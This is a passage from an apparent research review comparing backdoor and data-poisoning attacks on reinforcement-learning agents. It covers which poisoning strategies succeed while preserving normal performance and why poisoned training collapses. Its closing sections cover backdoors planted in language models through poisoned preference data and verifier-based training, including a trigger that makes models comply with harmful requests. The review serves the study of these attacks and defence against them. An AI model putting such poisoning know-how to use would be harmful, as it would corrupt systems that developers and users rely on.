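Over-modification harmed TrojDRL's agents and brought almost none of the expected gain in attack success. Their returns fell by about 25 points as the poisoning rate rose fourfold, a drop that is unlikely to be chance given standard deviations of about 10 over five runs. SleeperNets' returns varied with no clear pattern, and Q-Incept's hardly changed.

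Two further tests show that attack success depends heavily on what the attacker changes. When Rathbun and colleagues ran Q-Incept on CAGE-2 at a 1% poisoning rate without falsifying the recorded actions, success stayed below 5%, compared with 93% for the full attack. In Highway Merge, they kept the rate at 10% but gave the attacker a fully pretrained value network. Success rose from 62% to 93%, so poor value estimates, rather than too few poisoned steps, had been limiting the attack.

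These results are limited by the choice of two poisoning rates in each task. Above the higher rate, the return suffered under at least one attack, and below the lower rate, success began to drop sharply. As in *SleeperNets*, the experiments cover rates close to where attacks start to fail. A wider range might show little change over long stretches on either side, as Q-Incept did in Q\*bert.

### Attacks that fail on both measures

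In simulated robotics, some attacks badly damaged the agent's normal performance and still failed, so attack success and normal performance don't simply trade off. Rathbun and colleagues compared Daze with TrojDRL-C and SleeperNets-C, their own adaptations of the older attacks to continuous actions. All three attacks showed the trigger at 1% of steps. Each cell gives attack success, then the agent's average return.

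| Task | Unpoisoned return | Daze | TrojDRL-C | SleeperNets-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1,736 | 92% / 1,628 | 20% / 604 | 3% / 1,511 |
| Hopper | 2,085 | 94% / 2,322 | 26% / 985 | 8% / 1,932 |
| Reacher | −5.4 | 99% / −5.1 | 66% / −15.8 | 0% / −5.3 |
| Intersection | 238 | 92% / 227 | 66% / 224 | 99.8% / 159 |
| Waiter | 441 | 93% / 393 | 5% / 375 | 75% / 404 |

In Half Cheetah, a task with a running robot, TrojDRL-C succeeded only 20% of the time and reduced the agent's return to 35% of normal. Daze succeeded 92% of the time, and the agent kept 94% of its normal return. Some of the damage from TrojDRL-C may occur because it sometimes forces the agent to take the target action during training, which in this task makes the robot fall over or stop.

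Daze altered more of the training steps than rival attacks did. In Half Cheetah, the agent spent a further 2% of its steps acting at random, on top of the 1% with the trigger, so Daze affected about three times as many steps as the rival attacks. Rathbun and colleagues report, without giving figures, that raising the rival attacks' poisoning rates didn't improve them, and often greatly lowered the agent's return while attack success stayed the same or fell.

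These results are evidence against any simple rule linking the amount of poison to the harm, but they are weaker evidence against TrojDRL itself. In *TooBadRL*, Li and colleagues also ran TrojDRL on a Half-Cheetah robot trained with PPO, in different physics software, and got 87% success with 60% of normal performance. That success rate is 67 percentage points higher than Rathbun and colleagues got with their version of the attack on roughly the same robot. Their adaptation may account for much of the attack's failure.

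The ordinary trade-off does occur in the Intersection task, in which a robot crosses the path of another. SleeperNets-C succeeded almost every time there and reduced the agent's return by a third, although the standard deviation of 138 points suggests that the runs differed widely.

Rathbun and colleagues also compared the attacks in four Atari games, without the limit on rewards. Daze's success rate was between 97.6% and 99.9%, never more than 2.4 percentage points behind the best rival. The paper lists a poisoning rate of 0.3% for every attack, but several of the rivals' figures exactly match older results at lower rates. TrojDRL's success rates in Q\*bert and Breakout match those in *SleeperNets* at a poisoning limit of 0.03%, and Q-Incept's returns match those in the inception paper at 0.1% (0.05% for Breakout). This affects the claim that Daze preserves normal performance better. In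 Q\*bert, the paper lists a return of 18,052 for Daze and 17,749 for Q-Incept, but Q-Incept's return at a rate of 0.3% was 18,381.

### Poisoning only the states that matter

An attacker can try to alter less data by choosing more carefully which steps to poison. TrojDRL, which spreads its triggers evenly through training, altered about 0.025% of the steps in the tests that made it the standard for comparison. Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, cut this to about 0.003%. They argued, much as Foley and colleagues had, that intense poisoning disturbs the policy too much and makes the agent worse at its real task even when no trigger is present.

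Their attack ranks states by how much damage the target action would do:

attack value of s = value of the best action in s − value of the target action in s

At the warehouse robot's Dock, driving is worth 8.59 and handing over the parcel is worth 5, so the attack value is 3.59. In a state where both choices were worth the same, the attack value would be 0 and a trigger would be wasted. The opening moments of Breakout are like this, because one move may not affect the result. BadRL poisons a state only if its attack value is among the highest seen so far.

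In four Atari games, with 0.002% to 0.003% of steps poisoned, BadRL succeeded 100% of the time, and the agents kept between 94% and 100% of their normal performance. TrojDRL's success rate ranged from 16% to 99%. In Q\*bert, it succeeded only 35% of the time, and the agent lost 22% of its normal performance, compared with a 6% loss under BadRL.

Besides choosing which states to poison, Cui and colleagues tuned the trigger so that learning to respond to it would interfere less with the main task, an idea close to gradient alignment. When they kept the choice of states but tuned the trigger differently, attack success in Breakout fell from 100% to 0.4%. Their measure of success is also easier to satisfy than the one in *SleeperNets*, because it counts only the states that the attacker chose to poison during testing, while Rathbun and colleagues add the trigger to every state. The attacker also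 needs a simulator of the task to estimate the values.

Without the tuned trigger, poisoning only the most damaging states can backfire, because the attacker alters fewer steps and each one has to have a larger effect. The clearest case is BadRL-M's success of 0.2% in Highway Merge. Rathbun and colleagues explain that very few states in this task have a high attack value, so the attack seldom poisons anything. Those states are also the hardest to poison, because taking the target action there loses the agent the most reward. Ma, Sun and colleagues' bounds for fixed data sets are consistent with this, since the necessary change to the rewards grows with the gap between the best action and the target action.

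The 2025 retest by Li and colleagues had mixed results. Across nine tasks with PPO, BadRL, which poisons selectively and uses a tuned trigger, averaged 80% attack success and 94% of normal performance, better than TrojDRL's 77% and 81%. In the three robotics tasks, however, BadRL averaged 71% success and 98% of normal performance, while TrojDRL averaged 93% and 69%. In those tasks, the attack that did less harm to normal performance was also less successful, as a trade-off would predict.

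Q-Incept selects steps in nearly the opposite way, favouring records in which the agent's own action turned out much better or much worse than average. The attacker rewrites the good ones as if the agent had taken the trigger's target action, and uses the bad ones as evidence against other actions. The selection is partly random so that the poisoned steps still cover many different states. Rathbun and colleagues found that, in most tasks, the attack changed the recorded action in about half of the poisoned steps.

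This selection makes up for weak rewards but does not lower the share of data altered. In Q\*bert, Q-Incept needed a rate of about 0.03% to succeed reliably, and SleeperNets succeeded at the same limit with randomly chosen steps and no cap on rewards. Daze also picks its steps at random, since a malicious simulator has no rewards from which to estimate values. Li and colleagues instead adjust the frequency, poisoning more often while success is far below its target and less often if normal performance drops too low. The smallest share in any of these experiments, 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading, came from stopping the poisoning whenever the agent obeyed the trigger every time.

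## Whether the harm comes from unstable training or from a changed goal

Poisoning can lower an agent's normal performance in three ways, and its score alone doesn't show which of them has happened:

- Changed goal: the best policy for the poisoned problem differs from the best policy for the real task, and the agent learns the wrong one. The agent that walks in circles to collect bonuses is an example.
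- Failed learning: the best policy for normal states is the same as before, but training doesn't reach it.
- Spillover: the agent uses the same network weights in poisoned and normal states, so what it learns from poisoned states also changes its behaviour in normal ones.

The difference matters for predicting or reducing the damage. Steadier training should help an agent that is failing to learn, but it would only make an agent with a changed goal learn the wrong policy more reliably. Foley and colleagues' warning about instability concerns failed learning, *SleeperNets* concerns changed goals, and Ma and colleagues' idea that two tasks compete for one network concerns spillover.

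### How one false reward can grow

Value estimates can diverge when a learning algorithm combines three features, which Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the "deadly triad". The algorithm bootstraps, meaning it updates one estimate from another. It uses function approximation, so a limited set of parameters determines the values of all states, and adjusting one value changes others. It also learns off-policy, from data that the current policy didn't produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-learning has all three because it replays old experience and computes its targets with a neural network.

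Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a very small example in 1997, which van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use to explain the problem. It has two states and a single weight, w. The value of the first state is w and the value of the second is 2w. There are no rewards, so both values should be 0. The first state always leads to the second. If the algorithm updates only the first state, each update is

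w ← w + α(γ × 2w − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] × w

With a step size α of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 0 and an attacker inserts one false reward of 1, the next update raises w to 0.1. After 100 more updates with no further tampering, w is about 220. With γ = 0.4, each update multiplies w by 0.98, so w shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.013 over the same 100 updates. The effect of the false reward grows only when γ is above 0.5.

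The estimate grows because each update raises the target by more than it raises the estimate. Raising w by 0.1 raises the target by 0.18, so the gap widens every time. If the algorithm kept a separate table entry for each state, the second state's value would stay at 0 and the effect of the false reward would shrink by 10% per update. Bootstrapping methods change their own targets as they learn, and Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, traces such divergence to the fact that these methods typically don't minimise a fixed objective.

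The attacker plays a small role in this example, because any error in w, including a random starting value, would start the growth. The size of the false reward doesn't affect the rate of growth. A reward a hundredth as large would still bring w to 220, but about 60 updates later. Reducing the poison therefore only delays the damage in an unstable learner. In a stable learner, the effect of a single false reward dies out.

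The choice of data can restore stability. Suppose the second state nearly always leads back to itself. Updating it then multiplies w by about 0.96. With one such update for each update of the first state, w still grows, since 1.08 × 0.96 is about 1.04, but two bring the product just below 1. An agent that learned from its own current behaviour would visit the second state many times for each visit to the first, so w would return to 0.

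### Unrealistic values in practice

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens with neural networks by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. Nobody had tampered with the data, yet the estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often passed a million, but they never grew without limit, and they typically fell back below 100.

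Plain Q-learning produced unrealistic values in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after a single step, compared with 21% when it first added up ten observed rewards. Double Q-learning, a variant that computes targets with a slowly updated copy of the network and corrects a tendency to overestimate, lowered the rate to about 10%. Agents with unrealistic values generally played worse, but some with values around 1,000 still played reasonably well, apparently because they ranked their actions in roughly the right order.

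Prioritised replay, one of the settings in this experiment, could make poisoning worse. It draws a stored step more often if the agent's estimate for that step was far off. Strong prioritisation raised the share of plain Q-learning runs with unrealistic values from 52% to 77%. A step with a large false reward also has a large error. If the algorithm draws steps in proportion to their error, it draws a poisoned step with an error of 40 forty times as often as a clean step with an error of 1. A poisoning rate of 0.5% would then account for about 17% of the updates, until the agent learned to expect the false reward. Clipping the rewards would limit this effect.

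The best evidence on how tampered data affects different learners comes from offline reinforcement learning. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted 30% of the records in data sets for three simulated robots. They altered one element at a time (observations, actions, rewards or next states) and trained seven algorithms on the corrupted data. The table gives each algorithm's average performance loss compared with training on clean data.

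| Algorithm | Random corruption | Corruption designed to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| MSG | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| SQL | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| CQL | 42.3% | 66.8% |
| IQL | 31.2% | 46.0% |
| RIQL | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.4% | 13.4% |

The damage varied too much between algorithms for the data alone to explain it. With corrupt rewards on the Hopper robot, EDAC scored 2.6 and IQL scored 69.7, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. EDAC scored 100.8 when the actions were corrupt instead. If the random errors in the rewards averaged out to zero, they didn't change which policy was best, so EDAC's low score came from failed learning rather than a changed goal.

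Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards and next states, so half of the corruption couldn't affect it. It lost almost no performance under random corruption, but its average score of 23.7 was well below IQL's 43.6.

IQL was most vulnerable to corrupt next states, which cut its Hopper score to 1.3. A false next state puts the wrong value into the target, and some of these targets are extreme. Under the usual squared error, a record whose estimate is off by 100 has 100 times as much influence on the network's update as one that is off by 1. Yang and colleagues replaced this with the Huber loss, which caps the influence of large errors. They also rescaled the observations and changed how the algorithm combines several value estimates. The improved algorithm, RIQL, scored 51.5 with the same kind of corruption. Evidently a good policy could still be learned from the corrupted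 data, so most of IQL's drop in score came from failed learning and not from a changed goal. These experiments had no trigger or target action, so they don't measure a trade-off with attack success.

### Why PPO differs

Most of the attacks discussed so far targeted PPO, and the two-state example is a poor guide to how PPO fails. Because PPO discards its data after each round, a false reward can't stay in a buffer for thousands of later updates. Murphy notes that simple bootstrapping provably converges to a good estimate when the data come from the current policy and the function approximation is linear. This guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, cites an example of divergence in on-policy learning too.

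PPO also tries to keep each change to the policy small. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, define a measure of how much poison it takes to cause a larger change. Their "stability radius" is the smallest amount of poison in one batch that shifts the agent's action probabilities by more than a chosen amount δ in at least one state. They prove that any smaller amount of poison limits the loss of return. In slightly simplified form, the loss is at most

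4δ²γA/(1 − γ)² + 2δA/(1 − γ)

Here A is the most that any single action can be better or worse than the policy's average. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, a shift of 0.01 can lower the return by at most about 6 points, and a shift of 0.1 by at most 416. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so the second limit guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore can't rule out collapse after a fairly modest shift, though it doesn't predict one. The bound also covers only a single update, and small shifts can add up over many.

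Sun and colleagues tested an attack based on this idea on four policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO. In these tests, the timing of the poison mattered as well as its direction. Poisoning the updates that would shift the policy most almost always lowered the agent's reward further than using the same method on randomly chosen updates. Random changes to the rewards often did little, and sometimes the agent learned better with them.

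### Collapse without any poison

PPO can still collapse, even without an attacker. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots with clean data. Over time, the features in the policy network's last hidden layer tended to become less varied, and many neurons stopped responding to the input. When the agents took more passes over each batch, performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. The collapsed networks gave nearly the same action probabilities in every state, and their choices were close to random.

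PPO's clipping didn't prevent this, and Moalla and colleagues argue that it becomes ineffective once the features are poor. A likely reason is that clipping applies only to the actions in the current batch, but a network that can hardly tell states apart changes its behaviour in all of them at once. The collapsed agents didn't recover because their networks had also lost much of their ability to learn.

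A damaged policy also collects worse data, as when the robot stopped driving and rarely saw the Aisle again. This effect is extreme in a collapsed agent. If a reward requires ten correct moves in a row and each move has four options, an agent acting at random will earn it about once in a million attempts, so its data contain almost nothing that could help it recover. In most of Moalla and colleagues' tasks, the value network's features also deteriorated after the policy had worsened and rewards had become rarer.

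Full collapse of this kind should be easy to recognise in a poisoned agent. An agent that behaves almost randomly in every state can't respond to a trigger, so attack success would be no better than chance. The Hopper agents that Ma and colleagues damaged with a bonus of 10 still obeyed the trigger almost every time, so they had not fully collapsed. The Half Cheetah agents that Rathbun and colleagues attacked with TrojDRL-C fit full collapse better, since they lost most of their return and mostly ignored the trigger, but other kinds of failure would look the same.

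### What drives collapse, and what prevents it

Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) emphasises shifting targets. In one experiment, a network trained on fixed targets kept its features varied, but when the targets changed every 20 passes through the data, more neurons became inactive and the features less varied. The paper's remedy forces the features into a structured form that resists collapse. If shifting targets are the cause, Ma and colleagues are right to change their false rewards sparingly.

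In contrast, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, emphasise exploration. For continuous actions, PPO commonly draws each action from a bell curve of width σ, which tends to shrink during training. They prove, under fairly mild conditions, that as σ shrinks, the gradient and the sharpness of the loss grow at least as fast as 1/σ and 1/σ², respectively. Cutting σ from 1 to 0.1 would make the gradient about ten times larger and the loss about a hundred times sharper. A step size that was safe at the start of training could then be far too large.

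Grieco and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot whose floor became more or less slippery every two million steps. Plain PPO collapsed. A known remedy, which penalises large network weights and adjusts the optimiser, prevented the collapse and also kept σ larger. When the researchers made σ follow the same course in plain PPO, it did about as well. Reducing the step size as σ shrank also prevented collapse, but rewards stalled at just over 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods, so stability alone was not enough for the agent to keep learning.

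*Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026) also links PPO's collapse more to weak exploration near the current policy than to the network's capacity or the width of the clipping band. Its alternative limit on policy changes outperformed PPO across a range of tasks. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), PPO struggled to maintain its performance when the environment changed gradually, despite its clipping. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) mentions that learning may also stall because a batch is too small to show which update would help.

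This research used clean data, so it shows how PPO can fail but doesn't establish that poisoning causes the failure. It does suggest one way poisoning might. In the policies that Grieco and colleagues analysed, a single σ applies to every state. If an attacker gives a bonus only for actions very close to a target, the agent has an incentive to shrink σ in triggered states, which would also reduce exploration in normal states. Comparing σ in poisoned and clean agents would be a simple check.

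A network that has lost some of its ability to learn may also be harder to attack. Ma and colleagues poisoned agents on six control tasks, either during their original training or after it had finished. Attack success averaged 0.870 for agents poisoned during training and 0.745 for those poisoned afterward. Normal performance was slightly higher for the agents poisoned afterward, at 0.987 compared with 0.970. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower attack success to the trained networks' reduced ability to learn.

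### Spillover through shared weights

A simple calculation shows how poisoned steps can undo learning on the real task, even when training is perfectly stable. Let g be the average gradient from clean steps, pointing in the direction that improves real performance, and h the average gradient from poisoned steps. If a share β of the batch is poisoned, training moves the weights in the direction (1 − β)g + βh. For a small enough step, progress on the real task is proportional to the dot product of this direction with g:

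progress ∝ (1 − β)|g|² + β g·h

The first part shrinks as poisoned steps replace clean ones. The second part is positive if the two gradients broadly agree and negative if they conflict.

As an invented example, let |g| = 1 and |h| = 10, with a cosine of −0.5 between them. Then g·h = −5, and progress is proportional to 1 − 6β. At a poisoning rate of β = 5%, the agent still learns its real task at 70% of the normal speed. Above β = 1/6, or about 17%, training makes the agent worse at that task. The table shows the poisoning rate at which progress reverses for other values.

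| Cosine between the gradients | Poisoned gradient as large as the clean one | 10 times as large | 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| −0.5 | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| −0.9 | 53% | 10% | 1% |

Altering more steps or making each alteration stronger therefore does little harm unless the gradients conflict. If the cosine between them is 0, poisoning only slows learning. If it is positive, no poisoning rate below 100% reverses progress, and a large h can even speed up learning. Limiting the length of each update, a common safeguard, doesn't change these thresholds because it leaves the update's direction the same.

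The thresholds change during training because g becomes small as an agent approaches its best performance on the real task. With |g| = 0.1 and the other numbers from the illustration, the threshold for reversing progress is only 2%. But the damage tends to limit itself. As the agent gets worse at the real task, g usually grows again and pulls its performance back up, and h usually shrinks once the agent has learned the planted behaviour. Spillover alone should therefore cause a partial loss of normal performance more often than a runaway collapse.

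The Seaquest results from Foley and colleagues fit this account well. A policy that ignored the small changes to the pixels would have scored as well as before, so a changed goal probably doesn't explain the lost points. General instability should have hurt all the agents, but those poisoned to choose "up-right" scored higher than clean ones. Spillover would produce that kind of difference, because "up-right" is close to what a clean agent would do. Foley and colleagues didn't report the angle between the real task's gradient and the attacker's, which would have been a more direct test.

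Removing the delay from Ma and colleagues' attack did not lower normal performance, although it should have if the planted task tends to dominate early training, as they expect. On six control tasks, normal performance was 0.975 with or without the delay. On their multi-agent games, it was 1.000 without the delay and 0.944 with it, and it was also higher without the delay for the simulated robots described earlier. In the multi-agent games, removing the delay also cut attack success from 0.533 to 0.174, so the agents there may have done better because the attack was weaker, but that does not explain the results for the control tasks or the robots.

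Network design may also affect how far the damage spreads. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* explains that PPO's policy and value estimates can come from separate networks or share features. If they share features, errors in value estimates at triggered states can change the features the policy uses in normal states. Moalla and colleagues mostly used separate networks and still saw the policy collapse, so separation doesn't prevent every failure.

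### Experiments that would tell the causes apart

The most direct test for a changed goal is to run a clean agent in the poisoned problem, false rewards included, with an added rule that makes it take the target action whenever the trigger appears. This needs no new training. If the clean agent earns less reward than the poisoned agent, the poisoned agent has found a policy that suits the false rewards better than correct behaviour does. If the clean agent earns more, the poisoned agent has missed a better policy, because of failed learning or spillover. The table adds three tests and shows the results each cause would produce if it acted alone.

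| Test | Changed goal | Failed learning | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the clean agent with the added rule in the poisoned problem | It earns less than the poisoned agent | It earns more | It earns more |
| Correct the false rewards so that both problems have the same best policy | Harm disappears | Harm remains | Harm remains |
| Make training steadier | Harm remains or grows | Harm shrinks | Harm may remain |
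| Use separate networks for triggered and normal states | Harm remains | Harm may remain | Harm disappears |

The researcher can run the last test because, unlike the victim, they know which states contain the trigger. Counting how often the agent takes the target action without the trigger would also help. A high count would show that the planted behaviour had spread to normal states, while near-random actions in all states would suggest that training had collapsed.

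Several poisoning studies have run some of these tests, but none of those discussed here reports all of them on the same agents. Rathbun and colleagues compared full, half and no cancellation in Car Racing, which is close to the test with corrected rewards. But their agents kept nearly all their normal performance even without the cancellation, so the comparison gives little evidence about what causes harm. The gains from sharpness-aware minimisation in *Angel or Demon* suggest that failed learning is part of the cause, although the technique might also reduce spillover.

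Grieco and colleagues' experiment with σ is a good model for a stricter test. A researcher could record how σ changes while an agent trains on poisoned data, then force a clean agent to follow the same course. If the clean agent lost as much performance, the change in exploration would be enough to explain the harm without false rewards or a trigger. If it trained normally, the researcher could rule out that explanation and measure the angle between the clean and poisoned gradients, which takes little computation when the poisoned steps are known.

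## Whether the trade-off holds for fixed data sets and language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far learned by acting in a game or a simulator, so an agent that got worse also collected worse data. This can't happen in offline reinforcement learning, because the data set is fixed. If the warehouse robot's data set contains 1,100 records from the Aisle, they all stay there even after the robot has wrongly learned never to drive. But the robot also can't drive into the Aisle again and discover that it learned from a false record.

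If an action is rare in a fixed data set, nothing may correct an overestimate of its value, so many offline algorithms avoid such actions. CQL lowers their estimated value, BCQ restricts the agent to actions that resemble the recorded ones, and IQL avoids estimating the value of actions it hasn't seen. Like a cap on rewards, this caution can limit what an attacker achieves by pairing an unusual action with a large false reward, because the algorithm tends to avoid the action anyway.

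### Poisoned data sets for robots and driving

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained agents with nine offline algorithms on poisoned data for three simulated robots and a driving task. They wanted the agents to act as badly as possible whenever the trigger appeared, so they measured success by how far the trigger lowered the return, not by how often the agent took one particular action. The table gives averages over the nine algorithms at a poisoning rate of 10%.

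| Task | Loss of normal performance | Loss when the trigger appears for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.3% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 3.0% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane (driving) | 0.7% | 47.4% |

The average loss of normal performance was 3.4%. Gong and colleagues also tried rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and normal performance tended to fall further as the rate rose. The average loss for Hopper is high partly because one algorithm, BEAR, lost about 35%, and BEAR's results on Hopper vary a lot even without poison.

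The paper attributes the decline to agents seeing fewer clean records. In most tests, each poisoned record replaced a clean one, but other tests added poisoned records and kept all the clean ones. With this second method, the losses at a 10% poisoning rate were 8.7%, 0.3%, 5.6% and 0.6%. Across all four poisoning rates, the two methods differed by only 0.9% on average, so missing clean records can't be the main problem. Dilution still could be, because training draws clean records less often when poison is added. Adding 40% extra records, for example, makes poison 29% of the enlarged data set.

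Later training on clean data barely helped. Performance with the trigger present improved by 3.4%, 8.1% and 1.2% in three of the four tasks and got slightly worse in the fourth.

### Doubling the poison

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, provide the most direct offline test of over-modification. Their attack poisons only the records on which a trained agent's value estimates are furthest off, since these have the most influence on learning. The table shows results for agents trained with CQL. Each cell gives the normal return, then the return when the trigger appears at every tenth step. (A lower second number means a more successful attack.)

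| Task | Random 5% of records | Most influential 5% | Most influential 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,485 / 2,972 | 3,430 / 452 | 2,382 / 213 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,796 / 3,310 | 4,726 / 2,873 | 4,696 / 3,106 |
| Hopper | 1,989 / 1,031 | 1,941 / 33 | 937 / 34 |

Choosing well which records to modify made the attack far more damaging in Walker2d and Hopper, and it reduced normal performance by at most 2.4%. Doubling the amount of modified data cut normal return by 31% in Walker2d and 52% in Hopper. The attack became slightly stronger in Walker2d, did not improve in Hopper, and became weaker in HalfCheetah. This is close to what Foley and colleagues warned about, though only in two of the three tasks.

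The damage in Hopper also seems to jump past a threshold rather than grow steadily with the amount of poisoned data. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned only the second most influential 5% of the data, the agent still scored 1,820, compared with about 2,000 for an unpoisoned one. Either half of the poisoned data lowered the score by less than 200 points on its own, but the two together lowered it by more than 1,000.

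But the amount of poison can't be the whole explanation, because changing the kind of poison did similar harm at a rate of 5%. A different trigger cut Hopper's normal return to 978, and a different way of choosing the bad actions cut it to 997. BAFFLE's attack, at 10%, cut it to 951. These returns are so close that several kinds of bad data may make the agent fail in the same way. Zhao and colleagues report only single averages, without a measure of spread, so this is only a guess.

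The attack's apparent success also depends heavily on how often the trigger appears during testing. The 5% attack reduced the Walker2d agent's return by 87% with the trigger at every tenth step, but by only 8% with it at every twentieth.

### Less poison and a stronger backdoor

Removing poisoned data sometimes makes an attack more effective. In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that stays mostly quiet after training and becomes stronger once the data provider deletes part of the attacker's data on request. Before the deletion, the poisoning rate was at most 10% in five of their six settings and 15% in the other. In the main tests, they retrained each agent from scratch on the remaining data. The last column shows how much of its return the agent lost when the trigger appeared for up to ten steps.

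| Robot and algorithm | Normal return, before → after deletion | Loss with trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 3,646 → 3,637 | 5% → 26% |
| Hopper, BCQ | 3,443 → 3,595 | 19% → 45% |
| Hopper, IQL | 3,600 → 2,825 | 26% → 39% |
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 3,272 → 3,116 | 4% → 25% |
| Walker2d, BCQ | 1,716 → 2,654 | −6% → 33% |
| Walker2d, IQL | 1,712 → 1,438 | 13% → 32% |

The trigger did more damage in all six settings, by 23.4 percentage points on average, even though the data now contained less poison. Deleting the same number of clean episodes had a much smaller effect or none. Normal return rose 55% in one setting and fell 22% in another, so there is no consistent trade-off here.

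The largest apparent gain was for Walker2d with BCQ, but the loss in return grew there because the agent's normal return had risen. The return with the trigger present hardly changed, going from 1,822 to 1,777. Wang and colleagues point this out, and they don't claim that their agents perform as well as unpoisoned ones.

### How language models learn from rewards

Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge amount of text and usually fine-tune it on example answers. Reinforcement learning comes after that. In the version based on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to score highly with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on a fixed set of comparisons, which makes it a relative of offline learning. In mathematics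 and programming, a program called a verifier can often check the answer, so the reward is simply 1 or 0. A common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and scores each one against the group:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one answer in four is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets a score of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the rest less likely.

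Some causes of collapse in game-playing agents are weaker in language-model agents. GRPO compares answers with each other rather than with a value estimate, so a false reward can't grow through bootstrapping. The language model can also do a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, unlike the Hopper agents that Li and colleagues poisoned from the start of training.

### Poisoned preferences

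An attacker who tampers with human preference data can change only the text of the examples or which of two answers counts as better, and can't insert a reward of 40. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that this makes the effect on the policy less direct and harder to predict than the effect of changing numerical rewards.

Estimates of how much data an attacker must poison vary by more than a factor of ten. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Rando and Tramèr had to poison at least 5% of the preference data, which they thought might be impractical, while another team sometimes needed only 1%. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which 0.5% was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and other work that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the preference labels. These attacks had different aims, so the figures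 aren't a fair comparison of training methods.

Adding more poisoned data may bring diminishing gains. PoisonBench, a set of tests for preference learning, showed a log-linear relationship between the poisoning rate and the attack's effect, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). If the effect grows with the logarithm of the rate, raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% adds as much as raising it from 1% to 10%. An attacker would then have little reason to poison so much data that the model's general ability might suffer.

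Moderately high poisoning rates don't necessarily ruin the model either. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the preference data for a small model that reads images and text. On one task, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time, and the model answered 86% of clean questions correctly. Attack success and clean accuracy both held up over five passes through the data.

### Wrong rewards for checkable answers

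*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO "essentially robust" to preference poisoning because training on checkable answers uses no preference labels. However, in *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models trained this way by poisoning less than 2% of the training set, without altering the verifier. The trigger made the models comply with harmful requests, and their performance on ordinary tasks did not decline.

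There is more evidence on accidental errors, including on whether the amount of corruption matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems while deliberately reversing some of the test results. Sometimes they reversed every result for a whole group of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the model scored within one percentage point of clean training. It lost about two points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially from 40% upwards. The estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

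In the example with four answers, reversing the whole group changes the scores from +1.73 and −0.58 to −1.73 and +0.58. If this happens to a share p of the groups, the average score is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 30%, the good answer still gets +0.69 on average, so training pushes in the right direction at 40% of its usual strength. At 50% the pushes cancel out. (The algorithm also clips its updates, which makes the real relationship less tidy.)

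The harm from a given error rate also depends on how the errors are distributed. When Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reversed 10% of individual test results independently, the model's best score was 0.854, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups of results at the same rate and 0.900 with clean training. The 0.854 score comes from only two runs, but the comparison shows why the poisoning rate alone is a poor predictor of harm.

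Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. For random errors, theory predicts that learning proceeds at a speed proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 0.7 (1 − 0.2 − 0.1). Learning should stop when J is 0, and the model should get worse when J is negative. In practice, the effect varies by model. With random reversals on 40% of questions, a Qwen model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% after clean training, while a Llama model collapsed with reversals on only 30%.

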